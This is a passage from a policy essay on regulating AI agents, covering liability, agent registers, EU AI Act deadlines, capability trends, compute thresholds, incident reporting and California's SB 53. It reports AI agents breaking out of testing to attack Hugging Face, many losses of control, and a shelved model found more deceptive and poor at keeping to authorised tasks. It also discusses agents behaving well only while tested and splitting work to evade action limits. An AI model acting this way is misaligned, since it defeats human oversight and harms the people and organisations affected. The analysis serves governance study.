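The Dutch court's reasoning applies fairly well to someone who launches an agent after deliberately removing every means of stopping it, because that is a choice a court can hold them responsible for. It applies much less clearly to the developer of an open-weight model. Moonshot built a general model that a user might later turn into an agent for fraud, whereas the purpose of Pertsev's service was to hide the origin of money.

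*Van Loon* applies less well to AI agents, because they can't run on a blockchain the way a smart contract does. On Ethereum, the network that Tornado Cash uses, thousands of computers each repeat every calculation, and users pay a fee each time they use a program. A contract that nobody uses costs nothing to keep. Running a large AI model this way would be prohibitively expensive. An agent could keep its money on a blockchain, but its model would have to run on ordinary computers that somebody owns. A court can order the owner to switch them off, even if nobody owns the agent.

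The agent would also have to pay for the computers, but these can be inexpensive. AISI tested models on a simulated attack against a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At advertised prices, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack as GLM-5.2. An agent that used DeepSeek's model this heavily every day would need about $430 a year, which it might get from a single false invoice. But it would still need a seller willing to take the money, and a government may be able to find that seller.

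An agent that took over other people's devices would not need to buy computing power from anyone. But it would depend on thousands of owners not noticing, and any owner who noticed could unplug their device without a court order.

If investigators found the agent's savings, American law would let the government bring a case against the money itself, without naming an owner, as in *United States v. $124,700* (2006). Cryptocurrency is harder to seize than cash, because officials need the secret key that controls it or the help of an exchange that holds it. If only the agent has the key, they may have to wait until it spends some of the money.

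### Refusing unregistered agents

Businesses could refuse to deal with an agent whose operator cannot be found or stopped, instead of trying to chase it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an official register that ties every AI agent to at least one identified person or company. Each entry would come with machine-readable legal terms setting out what the agent may do. Software would check each action against those terms and current law when the agent tried to take it. Organisations would admit only registered agents, and agents would have to be registered to take part in the economy.

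Suppose a clinic's agent tries to rent a server. The hosting company looks the agent up in a register, sees that it belongs to the clinic and is authorised to spend up to $500 a month, and accepts the order. If the agent later misbehaves, the host knows whom to sue. The clinic can also withdraw the agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch". Every business that checks the register would then stop serving the agent, although the agent itself would still be running. This could help when an operator has lost control of an agent, because the agent would find it harder to buy what it needs to continue.

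The agent with the false invoices avoids registration, so it needs a host that accepts unregistered agents. Suppose 990 of the world's 1,000 hosting companies refuse them. An honest agent that has to deal with whichever company its user chooses would lose 99% of its business if it didn't register, so it registers. The fraudulent agent needs only one host and still has ten to choose from. Legislators could make it an offence to serve unregistered agents, which would allow the law to punish the remaining hosts. But some of those hosts would be in states that don't cooperate, as in Bogachev's case.

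Unlike the other partners, the clinics don't know they are dealing with an agent. They think a clerk at their supplier has written to them, so they don't think to check a register of AI agents. To protect them, the rule would have to require everyone who sends an invoice, including people, to prove who they are. Banks already ask for this when someone opens an account, and the RepliBench models' trouble with identity checks in 2025 suggests that such checks can work. But an agent with money can pay a person to pass the check on its behalf. The register would then lead investigators to that person, whom they could at least question, but who may know very little.

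Universal checks would also burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an engineer reporting a secret AI project. And refusing admission doesn't stop an agent that never asks for it. A register would not have kept out the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they broke into its servers.

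## Why rules and regulators fall behind

Even a company that courts can easily hold to account may be doing something that no rule covers yet. Legislators take years to write a rule, regulators depend on developers to tell them what a model can do, and a threshold that once identified the dangerous models may later miss them. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

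### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people could change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Its members could hardly have foreseen suburbs where people have to drive to buy milk.

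At the start of 2026, a legislator worried about AI agents would probably not have thought of shared message boards, which later mattered a great deal in the attack on Hugging Face. But if legislators wait until they know every such risk, millions of people may come to rely on agents to pay their bills, and any rule that slows agents down will be unpopular. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are still easy to reverse when a mistake is discovered. By that standard, an agent that its developer can update or withdraw is a better choice than a model whose weights anyone can download.

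Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant write about a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than legislatures and courts can respond. A legislature can take years to fix a problem it already understands. Passing laws faster would reduce that delay, but in a technology's first year lawmakers still wouldn't know what to put in them.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. The later dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the original deadlines come from the law firm Cooley.

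| Date | What happens | Original deadline |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | |
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices apply | Same |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | Same |
| August 2, 2026 | Authorities can begin enforcing those duties | Same |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications | August 2, 2026 |
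| August 2, 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 |

The rules for software that sorts job applications will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Sixteen months of that delay come from a postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Act leaves much of the detail of the duties for high-risk systems to technical standards, which the standards bodies hadn't finished. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that postponed the rules, also mentions in its preamble that member states were late in setting up the authorities and procedures for checking compliance. The postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. Until then, companies had to prepare for a date that would probably move.

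The same regulation shows that legislators can be quicker. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The ban applied from December 2, little more than four months after the regulation's publication. The harm was obvious and hardly anyone defended it. Rules for AI agents will rarely be so easy, because the same agent that tidies records can also delete a database by mistake.

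A long wait before rules take effect also gives companies a reason to release products early. According to Cooley, a company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Developers update AI agents so often that few agents may stay exempt for long, though some developers might leave a risky design alone to avoid the paperwork.

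### Tenfold in a year

METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures AI models by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

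If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold each year. The 27 hours would become about 270 after one year, or nearly seven working weeks, and about 2,700 after two, or well over a year of full-time work. During the EU's sixteen-month postponement alone, the horizon would grow about 22-fold.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) says that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, they would be a little less than four times as long after a year. The current horizon is also uncertain. In March, METR estimated one Claude model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take thirteen months.

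The growth rate of AI agents' time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would change the date at which agents can complete tasks of a given length by only about four months. The trend could still be biased, because METR may have recruited more skilled people for its harder tasks.

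Some tenfold increases in the length of tasks AI can complete are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal figures from two companies, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is only about eighteen months of progress. Naam says the gap is widening, in which case the delay would be longer. Models are also weaker at work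 that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even a perfect measure of task length would leave out much of what a rule has to cover. An agent can delete a clinic's backup in seconds, and doing so takes permission to reach the backup more than skill. Longer tasks wouldn't make a spending cap or a duty to pay for harm obsolete, but they would make a rule that relies on somebody checking the agent's work much harder to apply. In two years, a supervisor who now reviews a few days' worth of work at a time would have to review more than a year's worth.

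### What developers let others see

To write sensible rules about a model and check whether its developer follows them, regulators need information that usually only the developer has. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusual access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been, probably in large part because AI was helping to build them.

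Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they can't see it.

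Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race worse, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator who has to keep it secret. Drug companies already give regulators confidential details of how they make their products. A state can also require a company to hand over documents, whereas METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it.

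Anthropic accepts that outsiders can't see what goes on inside AI laboratories. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. This is better than no disclosure, but a company that publishes figures voluntarily can choose flattering ones and stop publishing when they look bad.

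Legal powers help only if the regulator has people who can use them. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after those duties began. In the preamble to the postponement law, legislators ask the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leave funding to the usual budget process. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, so even well-staffed regulators may see less of what these models do in future.

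### Limits on training computation

Several laws decide which models need the most scrutiny by how much computation was used to train them. This measure is convenient because a developer knows it before release and an outsider can sometimes estimate it. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Osogami applies this formula to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. With 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the model took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

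The developers of closed models seldom publish either number, and outsiders' guesses have been poor. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many of the models used considerably fewer, according to a passage that backslashN (2026) quotes in *backslashN's Shortform*.

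| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Covers a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, extra duties for the most capable models | 10²⁵ | Yes |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | 10²⁶ | No |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked | 10²⁶ | No |

Some of the most capable models in the world may therefore fall below California's 10²⁶ threshold. The law still covers Anthropic if any one of its models crosses that threshold, which Kaplan's "most" allows. But duties that apply model by model would not cover the models below it.

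Legal thresholds, like treaty limits, become less effective as developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. If their methods improved threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 3 × 10²⁵ next year and less than the EU's threshold in a little over two years. Llama 3.1 405B may have used more computation than some of this year's Claude models, yet it is far less capable.

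Legislators can allow for some of this. The EU's threshold only creates a presumption that a model is highly capable. The Commission can change the number without a new act of parliament, and it can designate a model that falls below it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10²⁵ since June. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that the lower number would affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That explanation flatters Anthropic, but the recommendation seems sensible. Repeatedly lowering the number would eventually cover many harmless models, so McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do.

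OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories use another measure, pretraining loss, to help set common limits. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it reflects better methods as well as more computation. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models could have the same loss and differ greatly in what they can do as agents.

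### Counting actions instead

Osogami's limit on how many actions an agent may take on its own doesn't depend on training, which matters because an agent's abilities depend increasingly on how much computation it uses while working. Regulators could try to limit that computation too, but Osogami thinks they would struggle. Some models get much more out of each operation than others. Agents can store and reuse results, so it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins. Many people can also run copies of the same agent at once, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous shortcut. An agent that keeps learning while it works blurs the line between training and use.

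Actions are easier to observe. OpenAI could count the actions a Dot takes on its cloud computer, and better training methods wouldn't make that count obsolete. The regulator also wouldn't need to work out the agent's effect on the whole world, as earlier proposals for limiting an AI system's impact tend to require.

The first difficulty is defining what counts as an action, since a single command can start a program that sends a million emails. Several agents could also divide a job so that each stayed within its limit, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were good at dividing work.

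Approval can also become a formality. If an agent may take 1,000 actions between approvals, its user has to approve a 10,000-action job ten times. If jobs grew a hundredfold, the user would have to approve each one a thousand times, and would soon stop reading the requests. Osogami would raise the limit as evidence of safety grows, but also warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date it had chosen in advance. Its record until then would look the same as a safe agent's, so it would be poor evidence for raising its limit.

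The limit would not have saved the clinics' records either, because their agent destroyed them in a couple of actions. A limit on autonomy would therefore have to supplement ordinary safety rules. It would work best on agents that a company hosts, because a person who runs an open-weight model at home can turn the counter off.

### When AI outthinks its overseers

A regulator might one day have enough time, full access and a good measure, and still not understand what an agent was doing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Rost's test case is a superintelligent AI with limited legal authority over people, such as the job of checking that states keep a treaty. That is the reverse of people regulating an AI, but Rost extends the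 point to AI systems that people oversee. Applied to regulation, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To hold an agent to account, people must be able to see what it did, judge its explanation and impose consequences.
2. Each of these requires them to evaluate the agent's conduct for themselves.
3. If the agent is far more capable than they are, they can't.
4. So all three checks fail together.

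The last step matters because separate checks protect people partly because they miss different cases. If three independent checks each miss 20% of serious misconduct, only 0.8% gets past all of them. If they all miss the same cases, 20% gets past. Rost's example is the separate checks on central banks. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and choose a different governor next time.

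Rost is right that checks can fail together, but step 3 is partly true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual mechanisms to work, so it follows almost automatically that they fail when the gap is radical. This doesn't show that any particular AI agent is that far ahead of its regulators, and METR's results on judgement suggest that today's public models are not.

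Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Regulators mostly face the first problem now, and even a simple program can cause it. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, although its maker kept the method as a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had a little information about each case.

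### How legislatures govern experts

Legislatures have long regulated chemists, aircraft engineers, central bankers and others who know far more about their work than legislators do. Most members of the US Congress couldn't explain how a drug works, but since 1962 the law has required drug makers to show through controlled studies that their products are effective. Regulators can judge those studies without understanding the chemistry, just as doctors gave patients lithium for bipolar disorder for decades before anyone had a good account of why it helped.

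The same approach suits AI agents whose results people can check. A regulator can count how often an agent deletes the wrong file without following its reasoning. Rost suggests that an AI's authority might have to be limited to areas where people can judge it by results. Results are much harder to judge when they take decades to appear, or when the agent can influence the figures people use to judge it.

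Drug trials also have the advantage that a drug can't tell it is in a trial. An AI agent may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, as Osogami points out. Regulators can make tests more realistic and monitor agents after release, but a sufficiently capable agent might still tell a test from real use. Other AI systems could help scrutinise agents, as rival experts scrutinise each other's evidence in court, but this would work less well if the systems came from the same developer and shared the same blind spots.

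Putting the burden of proof on developers works in more cases than testing does, because the regulator has a default when the evidence is unclear. If a developer must show that an agent is safe before releasing it, a regulator who can't follow the safety case can refuse permission. The developer then has a reason to make the agent easier to understand, or to release a simpler one. This rule would block some useful agents, and a regulator under pressure from industry might approve a case it didn't understand. The rule also depends on the agent staying contained until the regulator decides, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing.

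## What regulation can change when control is partial

Regulators who overlook some AI agents, misunderstand others and react late may still prevent a good deal of harm. Speed limits work like this. Plenty of drivers break them and the police catch only a few, but most people slow down somewhat and fewer of them die. Applied to AI agents, the argument runs:

1. The harm that AI agents do depends on how many people run dangerous ones, how often those agents cause damage, how bad the damage is and when it comes.
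2. A rule can improve at least one of these among the operators it reaches, even if other operators escape it.
3. The operators who escape do not cause enough extra harm to cancel the improvement.
4. So the rule reduces or delays harm, although nobody can stop every agent.

Hardly anyone would dispute step 2. Step 3 is less certain, because new operators may replace the ones who stop, and a single operator who escapes regulation might do so much damage that stopping the rest makes little difference.

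### A hundred risky operators

Suppose 100 operators run risky agents. A rule reaches 90 of them and stops 80% of those, or 72. The other 28 keep running their agents, including 18 who ignore the rule and 10 whom it never reached.

If the number of operators falls from 100 to 28 and each steals $10,000 a month from dental clinics, the clinics' losses fall from $1 million a month to $280,000. This kind of harm falls in proportion to the number of operators, here by 72%.

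The calculation is different for a catastrophe that needs to happen only once. If each of the 100 operators independently has a 0.5% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39% (1 − 0.995^100). With 28 operators, it is about 13%.

| Each operator's chance of causing a catastrophe | Chance of at least one, without the rule | Chance of at least one, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
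| 0.5% | 39% | 13% |
| 5% | 99% | 76% |

The rule stops 72 operators in both rows, but when each operator has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the remaining 28 still make one likely. The rule would have to leave no more than two operators to bring the total risk below 10%.

Partial regulation would still delay the first catastrophe. If each operator has a 0.5% chance per year of causing one, the average wait rises from about two years to seven. At 5% per year, it rises from ten weeks to eight months, which might be long enough to repair a known flaw in hospital computers.

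The example assumes that the operators who escape the rule are no more dangerous than the rest, which seems optimistic. If the ten who escape it each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 90 each have a 0.5% chance, the rule cuts the total risk only from 62% to 45%.

Partial control therefore helps most where harms add up, as with fraud, spam and most hacking, or where each operator is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It helps least where a single failure would be catastrophic and each operator is likely to fail. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a given developer builds a system that permanently escapes human control, so people who disagree about that chance will also disagree about how much partial control helps.

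### Gatekeepers and the fight against spam

An AI agent needs a computer to run on, usually a few accounts, and often a way to receive and spend money. The businesses that supply these things are gatekeepers, because they can refuse to serve an agent or its operator. If the state can't find an operator, it can still act through any gatekeeper it can find.

In the spam trade, some gatekeepers matter much more than others. In 2011 Kirill Levchenko and colleagues followed nearly a billion links from spam that advertised pills, fake watches and pirated software, then bought some of the goods to see who handled the money. Three banks processed the payments for 95% of the advertised goods in the study. A spammer can replace a web address in minutes, but finding another bank that will take card payments is slow and expensive.

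Hosting companies are easier to replace. In November 2008 two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian host whose machines directed several of the largest networks of hijacked computers. Worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds almost overnight, then climbed back over roughly four months. Two disconnections brought a large benefit, but sustaining it required someone to keep finding the replacement hosts.

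Enforcement may still hurt criminals who collect cryptocurrency, even though they don't need a bank in the same way. Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments fell by 35% in 2024, from $1.25 billion to $814 million. Police had disrupted LockBit, one of the biggest gangs, early that year. More victims were also refusing to pay, so the whole decline can't be credited to the police.

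Illicit finance is a more discouraging precedent. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seize about 0.2% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Banks and other financial firms in the United States filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023 alone. The rules may achieve more than the seizure rate reflects, because it leaves out criminals who gave up or paid launderers a large fee. Still, the precedent is a warning that gatekeepers can do a great deal of reporting without stopping much crime.

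In AI, chip makers are probably most like the spammers' banks, because there are few of them and nobody can replace one quickly. Cloud hosts are more like McColo. A register of agents would help hosts decide whom to refuse, but neither hosts nor chip makers can do much about a model already running on someone's own machine.

### Reporting incidents

If a company has to report an accident, other companies can check their own systems for the same fault. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The announcement may have prompted them to look.

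Better evidence comes from American state laws that make companies tell people when their data has leaked. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after the states adopted them, and estimated in 2011 that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, but these laws only start to work after the thief has the data.

SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) gives the deadlines as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't request the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), although the state may share them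 with legislators and other agencies. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary once a year. A rival developer could therefore wait many months to learn of a fault and then get too little detail to fix it. Aviation does this better because NASA, which has collected confidential reports from American pilots since 1976, removes the names and sends out safety alerts throughout the year.

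Reporting also depends on the company noticing an incident and admitting it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises the opposite worry, that companies will submit quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, making the useful ones harder to find.

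### Testing before release

A test before release can prevent harm to the public entirely if somebody can refuse permission. The best-known success is the American response to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women. When its US distributor applied for approval in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. She did not know that the drug harmed unborn children. By the time this became clear, the drug had injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States, where the company had handed out samples.

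Kelsey's refusal shows that a regulator can prevent a disaster without foreseeing it. The same caution also delays useful drugs, and counts of side effects don't include patients who die waiting for those drugs.

The European Commission can now do something similar with general-purpose AI models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it gained the power on August 2 to evaluate models and restrict their sale. However, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. A team that size might examine one model thoroughly but would struggle if five companies each released a new one every two months.

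Unlike thalidomide, an AI agent might leave the laboratory by itself, so a rule about release has to come with rules about how companies contain the models they are still testing.

### Liability and insurance

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, whichever legal doctrine makes it liable. Insurance can strengthen that reason, because insurers that charge careless customers more have an incentive to find out which customers are careless.

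American workers' compensation is a good test of what regulation can change when control is partial. Employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were at fault, and insurers set large employers' premiums partly by their past claims. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that workplace deaths would have been more than a fifth higher without the system. But employers and insurers had decades of accident records to learn from, and nobody has such records for AI agents.

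Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability would impede the use of agents if companies had no way to manage the risk, such as insurance. This seems right, because AI agents may all fail on the same day. Suppose 10,000 clinics each pay $2,000 a year to insure $200,000 of records, giving the insurer $20 million a year. If one bad update makes every clinic's agent delete its database, the insurer owes $2 billion, or 100 years of premiums. In late 2025 several insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies.

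Legislators could limit what insurers owe, or have the state cover the largest losses, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. That would keep insurance available, but it would also weaken the incentive to prevent the accidents that matter most.

### Protecting the targets

Regulators can also help potential victims defend themselves instead of regulating the operator. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's account of the report, the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

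Better security protects even against AI agents that nobody can trace, which is probably the most encouraging finding about them. A hospital that installs security updates promptly is safer from all 100 operators in the example, including the ten whom no rule affects. Security also reduces the harm that remains after regulation. If a rule leaves 28% of operators active and better security halves their success rate, only 14% of the original harm remains.

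The centre could count only the attacks it had seen, and it may have missed the best attackers. "Would prevent" also holds only if people do what they have failed to do for years. The British government says that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to apply for a certificate, so the controls probably explain only part of the difference. Most British businesses have never applied. Legislators could make such controls compulsory for hospitals, banks and device makers, which are easy to find.

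### Rules that cross borders

A company will sometimes follow one jurisdiction's rule everywhere because making two versions of a product is inconvenient. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, calls this the Brussels effect when the rule comes from the EU. After the EU required a common charging socket for phones, Apple put one in every iPhone 15, including those it sold in America.

The AI Act also covers companies outside Europe that offer their systems there. Other states have imitated SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with laws that New York and Illinois have enacted on safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer that has written a safety framework for California can presumably reuse most of it in the other two states.

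This works best for large markets. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that the UK lacks the EU's power to shape markets, so a strict British rule might just lead companies to withhold some products from Britain. Even the EU can't count on changing what companies sell elsewhere. In 2024 Meta said it would not release new image-handling models in Europe because of the EU's rules, and it didn't change its products anywhere else. Software is also easier to vary by country than a phone socket, since a developer can switch off a feature for French users in an afternoon.

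### What the new AI laws have changed

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce the gravest risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The law leaves companies to design their own precautions and gives the state some power to check them. The idea came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor had commissioned.

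In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said it was too early to assess how SB 53, the EU code of practice and similar rules would affect companies' risk management or actual harm. Ten months later there is evidence about what companies have published, but very little about whether the rules have made people safer.

In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the three major releases that followed. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, counts at least three violations. OpenAI is "confident" that it complies, and points to evaluations under an older framework, which doesn't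 assess loss of control.

Because of the law, a watchdog can now accuse OpenAI of acting illegally, when before it could only have accused the company of breaking a promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. In Europe, the same company could be fined up to 3% of its annual sales, or $1.5 billion.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how twelve developers change their frameworks. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven of the developers. He then checked whether a reader could tell what had changed from the company's own account of each revision. For 64% of material changes, a reader could not, though in about half of these cases the account mentioned the general type of commitment. Three-quarters of the changes to existing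 commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Published accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

In one revision, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" past rates of AI research with one without a number. When it announced the revision, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments were weakenings, but the share falls to a little under half when 173 new commitments are included. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code, added 57 new commitments in its 2026 revision. Language models did most of the coding of these changes, and no one else independently checked Zhu's decisions.

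SB 53 requires a developer to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify the change. The EU code requires signatories to say how and why they changed theirs, and to send the update to the AI Office within five business days. Neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Companies failed to identify 60% of changes in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign yet that it made revisions clearer. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every changed commitment, which would cost them almost nothing.

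SB 53's other main duty, incident reporting, failed to cover the Hugging Face attack. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Its preamble, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment, but OpenAI's agents were still in testing.

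California learned more through the older business laws behind its lawsuit, because OpenAI admitted the 80 losses of control to investigators using the state's general powers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says even then OpenAI supplied mostly public information and redacted messages.

The EU's AI Office also sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies, says the office's earlier approach was very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In July, however, the EU was not well informed. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the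 European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

Some of the most important things companies did in 2026 were voluntary:

| What the company did | Did a law require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI published a framework with risk tiers | Yes, SB 53 |
| Anthropic promised to justify changes to its compliance framework within 30 days | Yes, SB 53 |
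| Anthropic published marked-up copies of most revisions to its main safety policy | No |
| OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Not SB 53 |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Apparently not |

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. Shelving it despite competition from other companies probably did more for safety than anything companies published under SB 53.

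The law may have influenced that decision, but it would be wrong to give it the credit. California had already announced its investigation, and a company under investigation has good reason not to release a model that failed its own tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much this mattered. OpenAI could also have lowered its standards and released the model, which is the main reason to want such standards in law.

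### Many authorities and no "we"

California, the AI Office, fifteen attorneys general, insurers, outside testers and a law group with one lawsuit all put some pressure on OpenAI in 2026, and none had authority over the others. Political scientists call this polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority each make and enforce rules within their own area while taking some account of the rest.

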